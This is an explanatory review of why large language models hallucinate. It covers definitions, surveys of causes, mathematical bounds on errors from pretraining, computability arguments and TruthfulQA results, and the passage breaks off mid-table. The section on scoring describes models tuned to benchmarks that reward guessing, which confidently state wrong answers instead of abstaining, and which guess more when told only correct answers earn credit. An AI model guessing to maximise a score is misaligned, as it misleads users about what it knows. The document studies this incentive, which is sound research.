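# Why language models hallucinate: the proposed causes and the evidence for each

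## What hallucination is and which causes have been proposed

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output reads fluently whether or not it is true, and researchers call that output a hallucination when it is false or has no support in the material supplied to the model. Typical examples are an invented court ruling and a computer program that calls for a software package that does not exist.

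The term "hallucination" predates chatbots. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. It then spread to summarisation, and widened to include false statements about the world once models began answering questions without a source document. Survey writers now attribute hallucination to false or biased training text, rare and outdated facts, the model's internal design, fine-tuning, vague questions and randomness in choosing each word.

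### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the computation again on the longer text. This loop does not check claims against a source unless developers connect the model to a search engine or similar tool.

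The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They minimise the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. This formula has no term for truth, so false sentences in the text affect the weights in the same way as true ones. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives 2 to 15 trillion tokens as the usual amount of text for small open models. He estimates that Wikipedia contains about 6.26 billion tokens, roughly 0.3 percent of the smallest of these collections. Most of the rest comes from the open web. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state after training from its weights alone, without a source in its input.

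A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses the second model scores highly.

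When someone uses the finished model, the program still has to choose among the probable tokens. Always taking the most probable one, known as greedy decoding, tends to give repetitive text, so most products sample at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the sampling is. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

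Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Saudi Arabia is" and has only three possible next words: Riyadh with a score of 2, Jeddah with 1 and Dammam with 0. At a temperature of 1, the program prints Riyadh 67 percent of the time. At 0.5 it prints Riyadh 87 percent of the time, and at 2 only 51 percent. A low temperature helps here because the right answer already has the highest score. If training had given Jeddah the highest score, a low temperature would make the error more frequent.

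Two parts of the network, attention and positional encoding, recur in theories of hallucination. Attention lets a model weight earlier tokens when it computes the next one, so it can, for example, link a pronoun to the name it stands for. Positional encoding gives the model each token's position in the sequence. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position.

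### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucinations are most usefully divided into factuality errors and faithfulness errors. A factuality error contradicts facts about the world, as when a model names Jeddah as the Saudi capital (Alansari and Luqman, 2025, *Large Language Models Hallucination*). A faithfulness error contradicts or ignores the prompt, a supplied document or the model's own earlier text. In an example from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a user supplies a passage that puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in mountain ranges.

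An answer can be faithful to its source without being true, and the reverse. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address contradicts the prompt but says something true. They propose that evaluators make the standard of truth explicit by specifying a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that is relevant to the input, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims judged "unknown" do not count. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, instead class all unverifiable content as hallucination, while acknowledging that the matter is disputed. Two teams using these different rules could therefore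 report different hallucination rates for identical outputs.

A narrower definition of hallucination rules out some proposed causes. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) limits the term to output inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, and classes correctness about the world as factuality instead. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) likewise defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data do not support. Under either definition, a model that accurately repeats a falsehood from its training data is not hallucinating, so misinformation on the web cannot cause hallucination through simple repetition. Most surveys of causes use a broader definition, under which misinformation is one of the leading suspected causes. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) concludes that the field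 has not settled on one operational definition, and its own definition relies on a human expert's judgment.

Code needs its own definition of hallucination because most wrong code contains only ordinary bugs. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) treats existing software libraries and the user's context as the "facts of the world". Code counts as hallucinated when it relies on something those facts rule out, such as a library, function or parameter that does not exist; it would work if the imagined feature were real. A missing bracket or a loop that stops one item early is an ordinary bug. The paper reports invented library features in 8.1 to 40 percent of responses on three sets of programming tasks that require libraries. It rejects the definition used by Tian and colleagues, who also count plausible code that fails to run or to meet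 the requirements. Finer taxonomies exist, but the boundary between hallucinations and ordinary bugs matters most for causes, because a theory of why models invent functions need not explain why they write loops that stop early.

### The surveys' lists of causes

Alansari and Luqman group causes by the stage of development at which they arise. Huang and colleagues use three broader categories: data, training and inference (the use of the finished model). The table compares the main entries.

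| Stage in Alansari and Luqman | Cause | Proposed mechanism | Place in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Imitative falsehood | People often write a false claim, so it becomes a likely answer | Data |
| Data | Social bias | Associations in the text supply unsupported details, such as a nationality inferred from a surname | Data |
| Data | Knowledge conflict | Training sources contradict one another, and so does the output | No heading |
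| Data | Outdated knowledge | The weights stay fixed while the world changes | Data |
| Data | Long-tail facts | Facts that appear rarely in the text leave a weak trace in the weights | Data |
| Architecture | Attention | In long inputs the weighting spreads over irrelevant tokens | Training |
| Architecture | Positional encoding | In long inputs the signal for token position degrades | No heading |
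| Architecture | Left-to-right reading | Each prediction can use only what came before | Training |
| Pretraining | Shortcut learning | A surface pattern that usually predicts the right answer fails on unfamiliar input | No heading |
| Pretraining | Exposure bias | Training continues correct text; in use, the model continues its own mistakes | Training |
| Fine-tuning | Overfitting | A close fit to particular examples worsens behaviour on new inputs | Training, for new facts |
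| Fine-tuning | Misalignment | Training favours definite or pleasing answers over accurate ones | Training |
| Use | Ambiguous prompts | The model fills in what the user left open | No heading |
| Use | Sampling | Chance selects an improbable and false token | Inference |
| Use | Reasoning failure | The model holds the separate facts but does not connect them | Inference |

Some of the differences are only in classification. Both surveys say that attention becomes diluted as the input grows, but one lists this under architecture and the other under training. Other differences reflect a disagreement over scope. Zhang and colleagues treat bias as a separate problem from hallucination, along with incompleteness and ambiguity, whereas Huang and colleagues include it in their account of hallucination when it inserts an unsupported fact. In their example, a model's summary of a news item about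 a "Dr. Kim" places Dr. Kim in South Korea.

The larger difficulty is that the entries answer different kinds of question. An imitative falsehood says where the content of an error came from. Attention names a component, overfitting an outcome of training, and an ambiguous prompt a circumstance of use. "Reasoning failure" comes close to describing the error again in other words. Alansari and Luqman also have a stage for evaluation, where the culprit is inadequate metrics; as they describe it, this explains why developers fail to notice hallucinations more than why models produce them. (A mathematical argument that scoring rewards guessing would make evaluation a cause in the full sense.)

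Because the proposed causes act at different levels, a single mistake can have several of them. Huang and colleagues illustrate long-tail facts with a model that attributes phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, to the haemoglobin gene instead of the PAH gene. The fact is rare in general text, so the training data are one cause. But fine-tuning may also have taught the model to answer every question, and sampling may have picked haemoglobin over a better candidate. These causes can act together, and the wrong answer alone cannot show how much each contributed. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, face this problem with a report that GPT-3 invented medical prescriptions when given incomplete clinical prompts. They present this one observation as showing the effect of gaps in data, mismatched training or inference heuristics.

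Their survey also shows how loosely the literature uses the word "cause". They kept 30 of 157 candidate articles and coded a study under "Cause" if it explains the mechanisms or conditions that produce hallucination, even if no experiment isolates the mechanism. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless treats hallucinations as systematic failures traceable to specific weaknesses, and proposes choosing remedies to match those weaknesses.

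The citations for the causes Alansari and Luqman list vary in strength. For the claim that positional encoding deteriorates in long texts, they cite only a general argument by Banerjee and colleagues that LLMs will always hallucinate. Their passage on attention relies on another survey and an experiment with an artificial task called flip-flop language modelling. For overfitting, they first cite a survey of detection methods, then a fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. On ambiguous prompts, they write that a model asked to "explain recent breakthroughs in energy" might respond with an invented claim about "quantum solar cells", but their next sentence says the vague prompt "led" the model to invent it, as if this had happened. The example is an illustration and includes no comparison with a precise prompt on the same subject. The long-tail entry has stronger support because researchers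 have measured how accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents in the training text.

### What would show a cause

Calling something a cause of hallucination would be justified if errors vary with it, changing it changes the errors, and the comparison holds other possible causes fixed. A plausible mechanism is a reason to run such a test but cannot replace it.

For long-tail facts, the correlation that Huang and colleagues report between accuracy and the number of relevant documents meets only the first requirement. Obscure facts also differ from famous ones in other ways, because the names may be easier to confuse or the few available sources may disagree. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same model, one of them with extra documents about a random selection of rare facts, and ask both the same questions under the same sampling settings. If errors fell for the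 selected facts and not for the rest, that would be good evidence that low frequency in the training data causes errors. Pretraining a large model twice is very expensive, so such experiments tend to use small models or fine-tuning.

Even with that result, rarity may explain why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of abstaining, that is, declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* separates hallucination from failure to learn a fact, since a model that has not learned the fact could produce nothing or something generic. An experiment therefore has to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Otherwise a change that only makes the model answer less often will look like a gain in knowledge. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that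 Zhang and colleagues describe, counts the three separately.

Sampling is much easier to test, because a researcher can change the temperature and leave the weights, the prompt and the training text alone. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which greedy decoding beat sampling on several benchmarks, so randomness probably does add errors. But Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite work by Spracklen and colleagues in which models kept naming nonexistent software packages under greedy decoding, and conclude that such hallucinations are not due to sampling. The finding shows only that they can occur without sampling, which may still make them more frequent. In those cases the false name already had the highest score, like Jeddah in the example above, so the explanation has to cover how it came to score highest.

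The architectural causes are the hardest to test in this way. Brunello notes that the layers of a transformer, the network design behind current LLMs, depend on one another so closely that even a small change can have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by training small models on artificial tasks where they control every input. These experiments can show that a mechanism is able to produce errors, but researchers need to test full-size models on ordinary text to find out whether it produces the errors that users encounter.

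## Mathematical proofs about training and scoring

To isolate one cause of errors, an experiment on a trained model has to hold many others fixed. A proof can assume the others are absent and show that the one cause is enough to produce errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this approach to argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training text contained no errors. They also argue that these errors survive later training because most tests of finished models reward guessing. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

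Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) first made the argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Generating statements and judging them

The proof connects two tasks. One is generation, in which a model produces a statement. The other is classification, in which a program receives a statement and labels it valid or invalid. Any language model can do the classification without further training: one looks up the probability that the model gives to the statement, and labels it valid if this exceeds a cutoff. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on a mixture. Half of the test consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution,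 and half of false statements picked uniformly at random. Their Theorem 1 then states that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. Both are finite, and |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- p(x) is the probability of statement x in the distribution that supplies the training text. The theorem assumes that p gives no probability to E, so the text has no errors.
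- p̂(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to x.
- The error rate is p̂(E), the chance that a generated statement is false.
- The misclassification rate is the share of the half-and-half test that the classifier labels wrongly when the cutoff is 1/|E|.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of all statements to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff.

The factor of two arises because half of the test is drawn evenly from E, the set of false statements. Suppose the model gives one of these statements a probability above 1/|E|. The classifier labels it valid, which adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. The same statement adds more than 1/|E| to the model's error rate, which is more than twice as much.

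The classifier can also misclassify a valid statement if the model gives it a probability at or below the cutoff. If such statements make up a large share of the training distribution, a similar share of the model's probability, to within δ, must be on statements at or below the cutoff. The valid ones can account for a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must be on false statements.

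For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the plausible statements are the 365 possible dates. One is valid and 364 are false, so the cutoff is 1/364. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date lies above the cutoff, so δ = 0. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364, or 99.725 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

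Adding abstentions to the training text may reduce these errors only in proportion to how often the abstentions occur. Suppose that half of the text about such people gives the date and half reads "I don't know", which counts as valid. A model that reproduces this pattern abstains half the time and spreads the other half of its probability over the dates. It is wrong 182/365 of the time, or 49.9 percent, and the bound is 180/364, or 49.5 percent.

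A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because δ then rises to 1/2 and the bound falls below zero. But such a model fails to meet the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the training text.

### Why pretraining should keep δ small

The term δ measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated in the usual sense if the probability it gives an answer matches how often such answers are right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on 30 percent of those days. Theorem 1 uses a much weaker form of calibration, which requires only that high-probability statements, defined by a single cutoff, come up equally often in the model's output and the training distribution. The uninformed birthday model meets this condition, so calibration in this sense does not require knowledge.

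Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. They multiply the probability of every statement above the cutoff by a factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument applies to any network flexible enough to make this adjustment.

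The loss in this argument is an average over the whole distribution p, but developers minimise it on a finite sample. A model that recited its training text word for word would fit that sample perfectly and never state a falsehood. Its δ would be roughly the probability under p of text outside the sample. The preprint mentions this possibility but excludes it because such a model fails to estimate the distribution of language. The theorem therefore applies to models that generalise beyond their training text, as useful models do.

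The empirical support for calibration is indirect. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reproduces OpenAI's calibration curves and notes that calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from calibration over freely generated statements.

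### Facts seen exactly once

Theorem 1 gives a number only when the classifier's error rate is known. For facts that follow no pattern, that rate depends on how many of them the training text omits. Kalai and Vempala estimated how many are omitted with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday comes up only once. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next mention has a 20 percent chance of concerning somebody new. This is because if you set one mention aside at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the same person doesn't appear among the other 999.

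In Kalai and Vempala's setting, each document contains at most one fact, the model receives no prompt and the training text has no errors. With at least 99 percent probability over training sets of n documents,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × |facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√n.

The bound relies on a regularity assumption, that all unseen claims are on average equally likely to be true. A typical example is the claim that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody can work out from other text whether it is true. If half of all such claims appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the claims of this type that it generates.

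The 2026 paper extends the result to prompts and abstentions. Here each question c has a single correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions, and there is only one way to write it. Let N be the number of training examples, and let the singleton rate be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. With at least 99 percent probability,

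error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of false answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The correction terms make the guarantee somewhat weaker. With a million training examples the term in N takes away 12 percentage points, and with 100 million it takes away 1.5. In the larger case the guaranteed error rate is about 18 percent, less δ.

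The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Training cannot depend on answers that were not in the training data, so the answers to unseen questions can be treated as if they were drawn after training. Any classifier then has an average misclassification rate of 1/2 on those questions, which by Theorem 1 implies generation errors.

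The facts seen once serve to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, so the result does not depend on models forgetting what they saw only once. The supplement demonstrates this with an algorithm that memorises every answer in its training data, including those that appear once, and guesses at random on the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate almost equals the singleton rate, but all of its errors concern facts it never saw. Surveys propose a different mechanism for long-tail facts, in which rare facts leave only a weak trace in the weights. Testing this explanation requires measuring accuracy on facts that appear at different frequencies.

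The theory has more trouble explaining invented book and article titles. Publications tend to appear many times, on the author's web page, in publication indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors, yet false references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason, since the model's weights must also store many other kinds of information.

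The later paper places such cases under "poor models", meaning models that cannot represent the pattern or do not fit it well. Its clearest example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

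The evidence for modern models is less rigorous. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled out the word and found one. Assuming both models had similar training data, the preprint suggests that the model matters more than the data, but this was not a controlled comparison.

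### How scoring rewards guessing

Everything so far concerns pretrained models, but the chatbots people use have been trained further. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the joint work, Vempala (2025) says that this further training could in principle eliminate hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how developers score their models.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date and no chance if it abstains. Under this rule, some guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", however uncertain the model is.

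A penalty changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose L points and an abstention earn 0. If an answer is correct with probability q, its expected score is q − (1 − q)L. This is above zero when q(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if q exceeds

t = L/(1 + L).

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is 0. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points raise it to 50, 75 and 90 percent. Giving t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold as a fraction, and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

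Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten well-known benchmarks that leaderboards featured in mid-2025. Nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric could treat an abstention as unhelpful and give it 3 or 4 points, but give 5 or 6 to a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

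A model that ranks higher on accuracy can also give far more wrong answers. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When told in the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, above o4-mini's 20.2 percent under the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7 percent. The weights and questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that an instruction about scoring can change how often a model guesses.

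The paper's main experiment tested whether scoring rules favour a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains otherwise. The researchers ran four leading models in February 2026, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. The table gives average scores per question.

| Model | Method | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
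|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | One answer | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two answers compared | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | One answer | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Two answers compared | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | One answer | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Two answers compared | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One answer | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
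| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two answers compared | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Most leaderboards don't tell models the scoring rule or penalize wrong answers. Under those conditions, comparing answers lowered every model's score even though it reduced errors, so a developer who cared only about that score would reject the method. When the rule was stated, the method raised every score. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

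The table also shows that much of the gain comes from the penalty alone, because comparing answers already helped when the penalty was 1 and the prompt did not mention it. The gains under a stated rule with no penalty come from a different procedure, in which the instructions forbid abstaining and the model picks the better of its two answers.

None of this measures how much scoring contributes to hallucination. Researchers would have to train or select models under different scoring rules and compare their errors. Kalai and colleagues have shown that scoring creates an incentive to guess, and have given evidence that models respond to stated rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers also sometimes resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even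 though the model's abstentions lowered its accuracy.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Other researchers have tried to prove that every language model must hallucinate. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the correct outputs. They show that LLMs cannot learn all computable functions, and conclude that models used as general problem solvers will hallucinate.

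*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the underlying argument, known as diagonalisation. It lists all models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than the output of h₀, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than the output of h₁, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. The paper also claims that each model makes infinitely many errors, but its construction pairs question k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it guarantees only one error per model. Pairing the questions with models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would repair the proof, because every model would then recur infinitely often.

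This "truth" is defined only to contradict the models, unlike ordinary facts such as the chemical symbol for gold. The halting problem provides a more natural example. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. If a model that always answers yes or no were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a finite table of corrections would produce the algorithm that Turing ruled out. Any such model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

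Kalai and colleagues reply in their preprint that a non-hallucinating model is easy to build. It could consist of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's post also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

The two sides define error differently. In the diagonal argument, an abstention counts as a failure unless it is the specified output, and the halting argument permits only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal but treat it as showing that the model is incomplete. If abstentions are acceptable, as they are under this report's definition, the computability proofs show only that no model can answer everything correctly, not that hallucination is inevitable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless concludes from them that models cannot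 eliminate their own hallucinations and need outside help.

That a very limited model can avoid hallucinating does not show that a useful one can, because a useful model has to abstain on the right questions. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2 percent of SimpleQA questions, but 57 percent of the answers it gave were wrong.

Suzuki and colleagues accept that errors are inevitable, but argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that this inevitability cannot explain the problems of practical LLMs. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give users a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards, users will encounter an error about once in a million queries.

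*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) also studies the rate of errors. It uses a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection. At each step the opponent reveals a new string from the language, and an algorithm must produce a string in the language that the opponent has not yet revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already proved that for any countable collection (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

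Panigrahi and colleagues show that some uncountable collections of languages make errors unavoidable in the long run. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection for which an algorithm can keep its long-run share of errors to β but no algorithm can do better. For one collection, an opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. These results have little bearing on chatbots, because languages that a grammar or computer program can describe form a countable collection. The older, more favorable result holds for those languages, though it sets no limit on when the last error occurs. The algorithm also has to produce a string at every step, so it cannot abstain.

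### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework to examine whether models can avoid hallucinating by being uncalibrated. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements not in the training data. A model that innovates hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not it is calibrated. On average, at least the same fraction of the probability it gives to new statements goes to false ones. If K is a thousandth of |U|, both lower bounds are 99.9 percent.

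This seriously qualifies the claim that calibration causes the errors. In this framework, abandoning calibration helps only if the model stops saying anything new. The database example is consistent with this, since a database repeats stored answers.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, even for a model that has learned addition, 11 is no more likely than 12 to be the correct completion of "3 + 8 =" unless the sum appeared in the training data. Real models can often use rules to produce new true statements, and Kalai and Vempala explicitly exclude such systematic facts from their bound. Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework doesn't account for meaning. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it.

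Their experiment relaxes this a little. They trained simple models that predict each word from a few preceding ones on 2,350 customer reviews, then had people and four LLMs judge the output. The rate of new statements closely tracked the rate of hallucination. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, so the experiment tested for garbled text more than for false claims.

### What the assumptions cover

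The pretraining result assumes error-free training text. This makes it stronger in one respect, because the errors it predicts cannot be explained as repetitions of other people's mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect real, flawed text to produce still more errors, but do not prove it. They discuss false training text informally, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". Kalai and Vempala also accept false and outdated text as causes of hallucination that their theorem does not address. Assuming that every source is correct also rules out conflicts between training sources.

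The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive. Birthdays nearly satisfy it, but a person's name may offer clues to their nationality, and a book's title to its subject. Where such patterns exist, a model can do better than chance on facts it has not seen, and the singleton rate no longer sets the minimum error rate. Theorem 1 still holds, but applying it requires working out the misclassification rate for those facts.

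Another limitation is that the version of Theorem 1 with prompts is informative only when applied to one kind of question at a time. This version replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of false responses to any prompt. If the prompts include both a request for a poem, which has an enormous number of valid responses, and a yes-or-no question, which has one false answer, this term is so large that the bound falls far below zero.

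The proofs do not cover several of the causes that surveys list. The preprint mentions unfamiliar prompts, such as a question about whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, but does not derive a bound for them. Its definition of error does not account for ambiguous prompts. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is wrong, but nothing in the prompt or the response shows why. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason why a model must make faithfulness errors, in which it contradicts a document it has been given, since a program could check the output against the document and discard the mistakes.

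They also reject, on statistical grounds, the architectural explanation that predicting one token at a time forces a model into error. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be written as a series of next-token predictions. A particular network may still be unable to compute the right predictions. Theorem 1 would cover the resulting errors, but it does not show which component caused them. Proofs about what attention can compute are a separate line of work.

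The theorems also don't predict which false statement a model will produce. In the birthday model, every wrong date is equally likely. In shortcut learning, social bias and imitative falsehoods, one wrong answer is much more likely than the others, and explaining why requires evidence about what the training text contains.

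## Tests built on common human misconceptions

If people often write the same false claim, a model that imitates their writing well will repeat it. Suppose the training text contains many answers to a question, and 70 percent of them give a misconception while the rest give the truth. A calibrated model assigns the misconception a probability of 0.7, so at temperature 1 it repeats the misconception about 70 percent of the time. This rises to 84 percent at temperature 0.5 (if each answer is a single token) and 100 percent under greedy decoding.

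Better imitation does not help. If q is the probability that the model gives to the misconception, the average pretraining loss on these answers is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

A model that has not yet been trained on the subject and gives the misconception half the time (q = 0.5) has a loss of 0.69. Training raises q toward 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61, so the model repeats the misconception more often. A model that gave the true answer 99 percent of the time would have a loss of 3.23.

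*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer with a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. The paper contrasts this with an arithmetic mistake by GPT-3, which answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer mistakes from poor learning but to produce more imitative falsehoods. These falsehoods require false training text, unlike the errors in Kalai and colleagues' proofs, which arise even when the training text has no errors.

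### How TruthfulQA works

To test this prediction, Lin and colleagues put together 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and superstitions. They tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (weights), and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

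The researchers graded the answers themselves, without seeing which model had written them. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false. Even "I have no comment" counted as true, so they also graded whether each answer was informative.

The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for humans. The human figure comes from one person who answered 250 questions with internet access, which the models lacked, so it better reflects what a careful person can look up than what people generally believe.

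The 58 percent score also depended on instructions in the prompt for the largest GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The same model scored 20 percent with the default prompt and 12.5 percent with sample answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. Most of the improvement from the default prompt to the cautious one came from answers that gave little or no information, as the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2 to 21.4 percent.

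### Why larger models scored worse

The largest model in each of the three GPT families that Lin and colleagues tested was the least truthful. The table gives their results for GPT-3 with the default prompt. The last column is an average on a scale from 0 to 1, for the unfiltered questions only.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Truth score, unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
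| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 0.378 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 0.316 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 0.258 |
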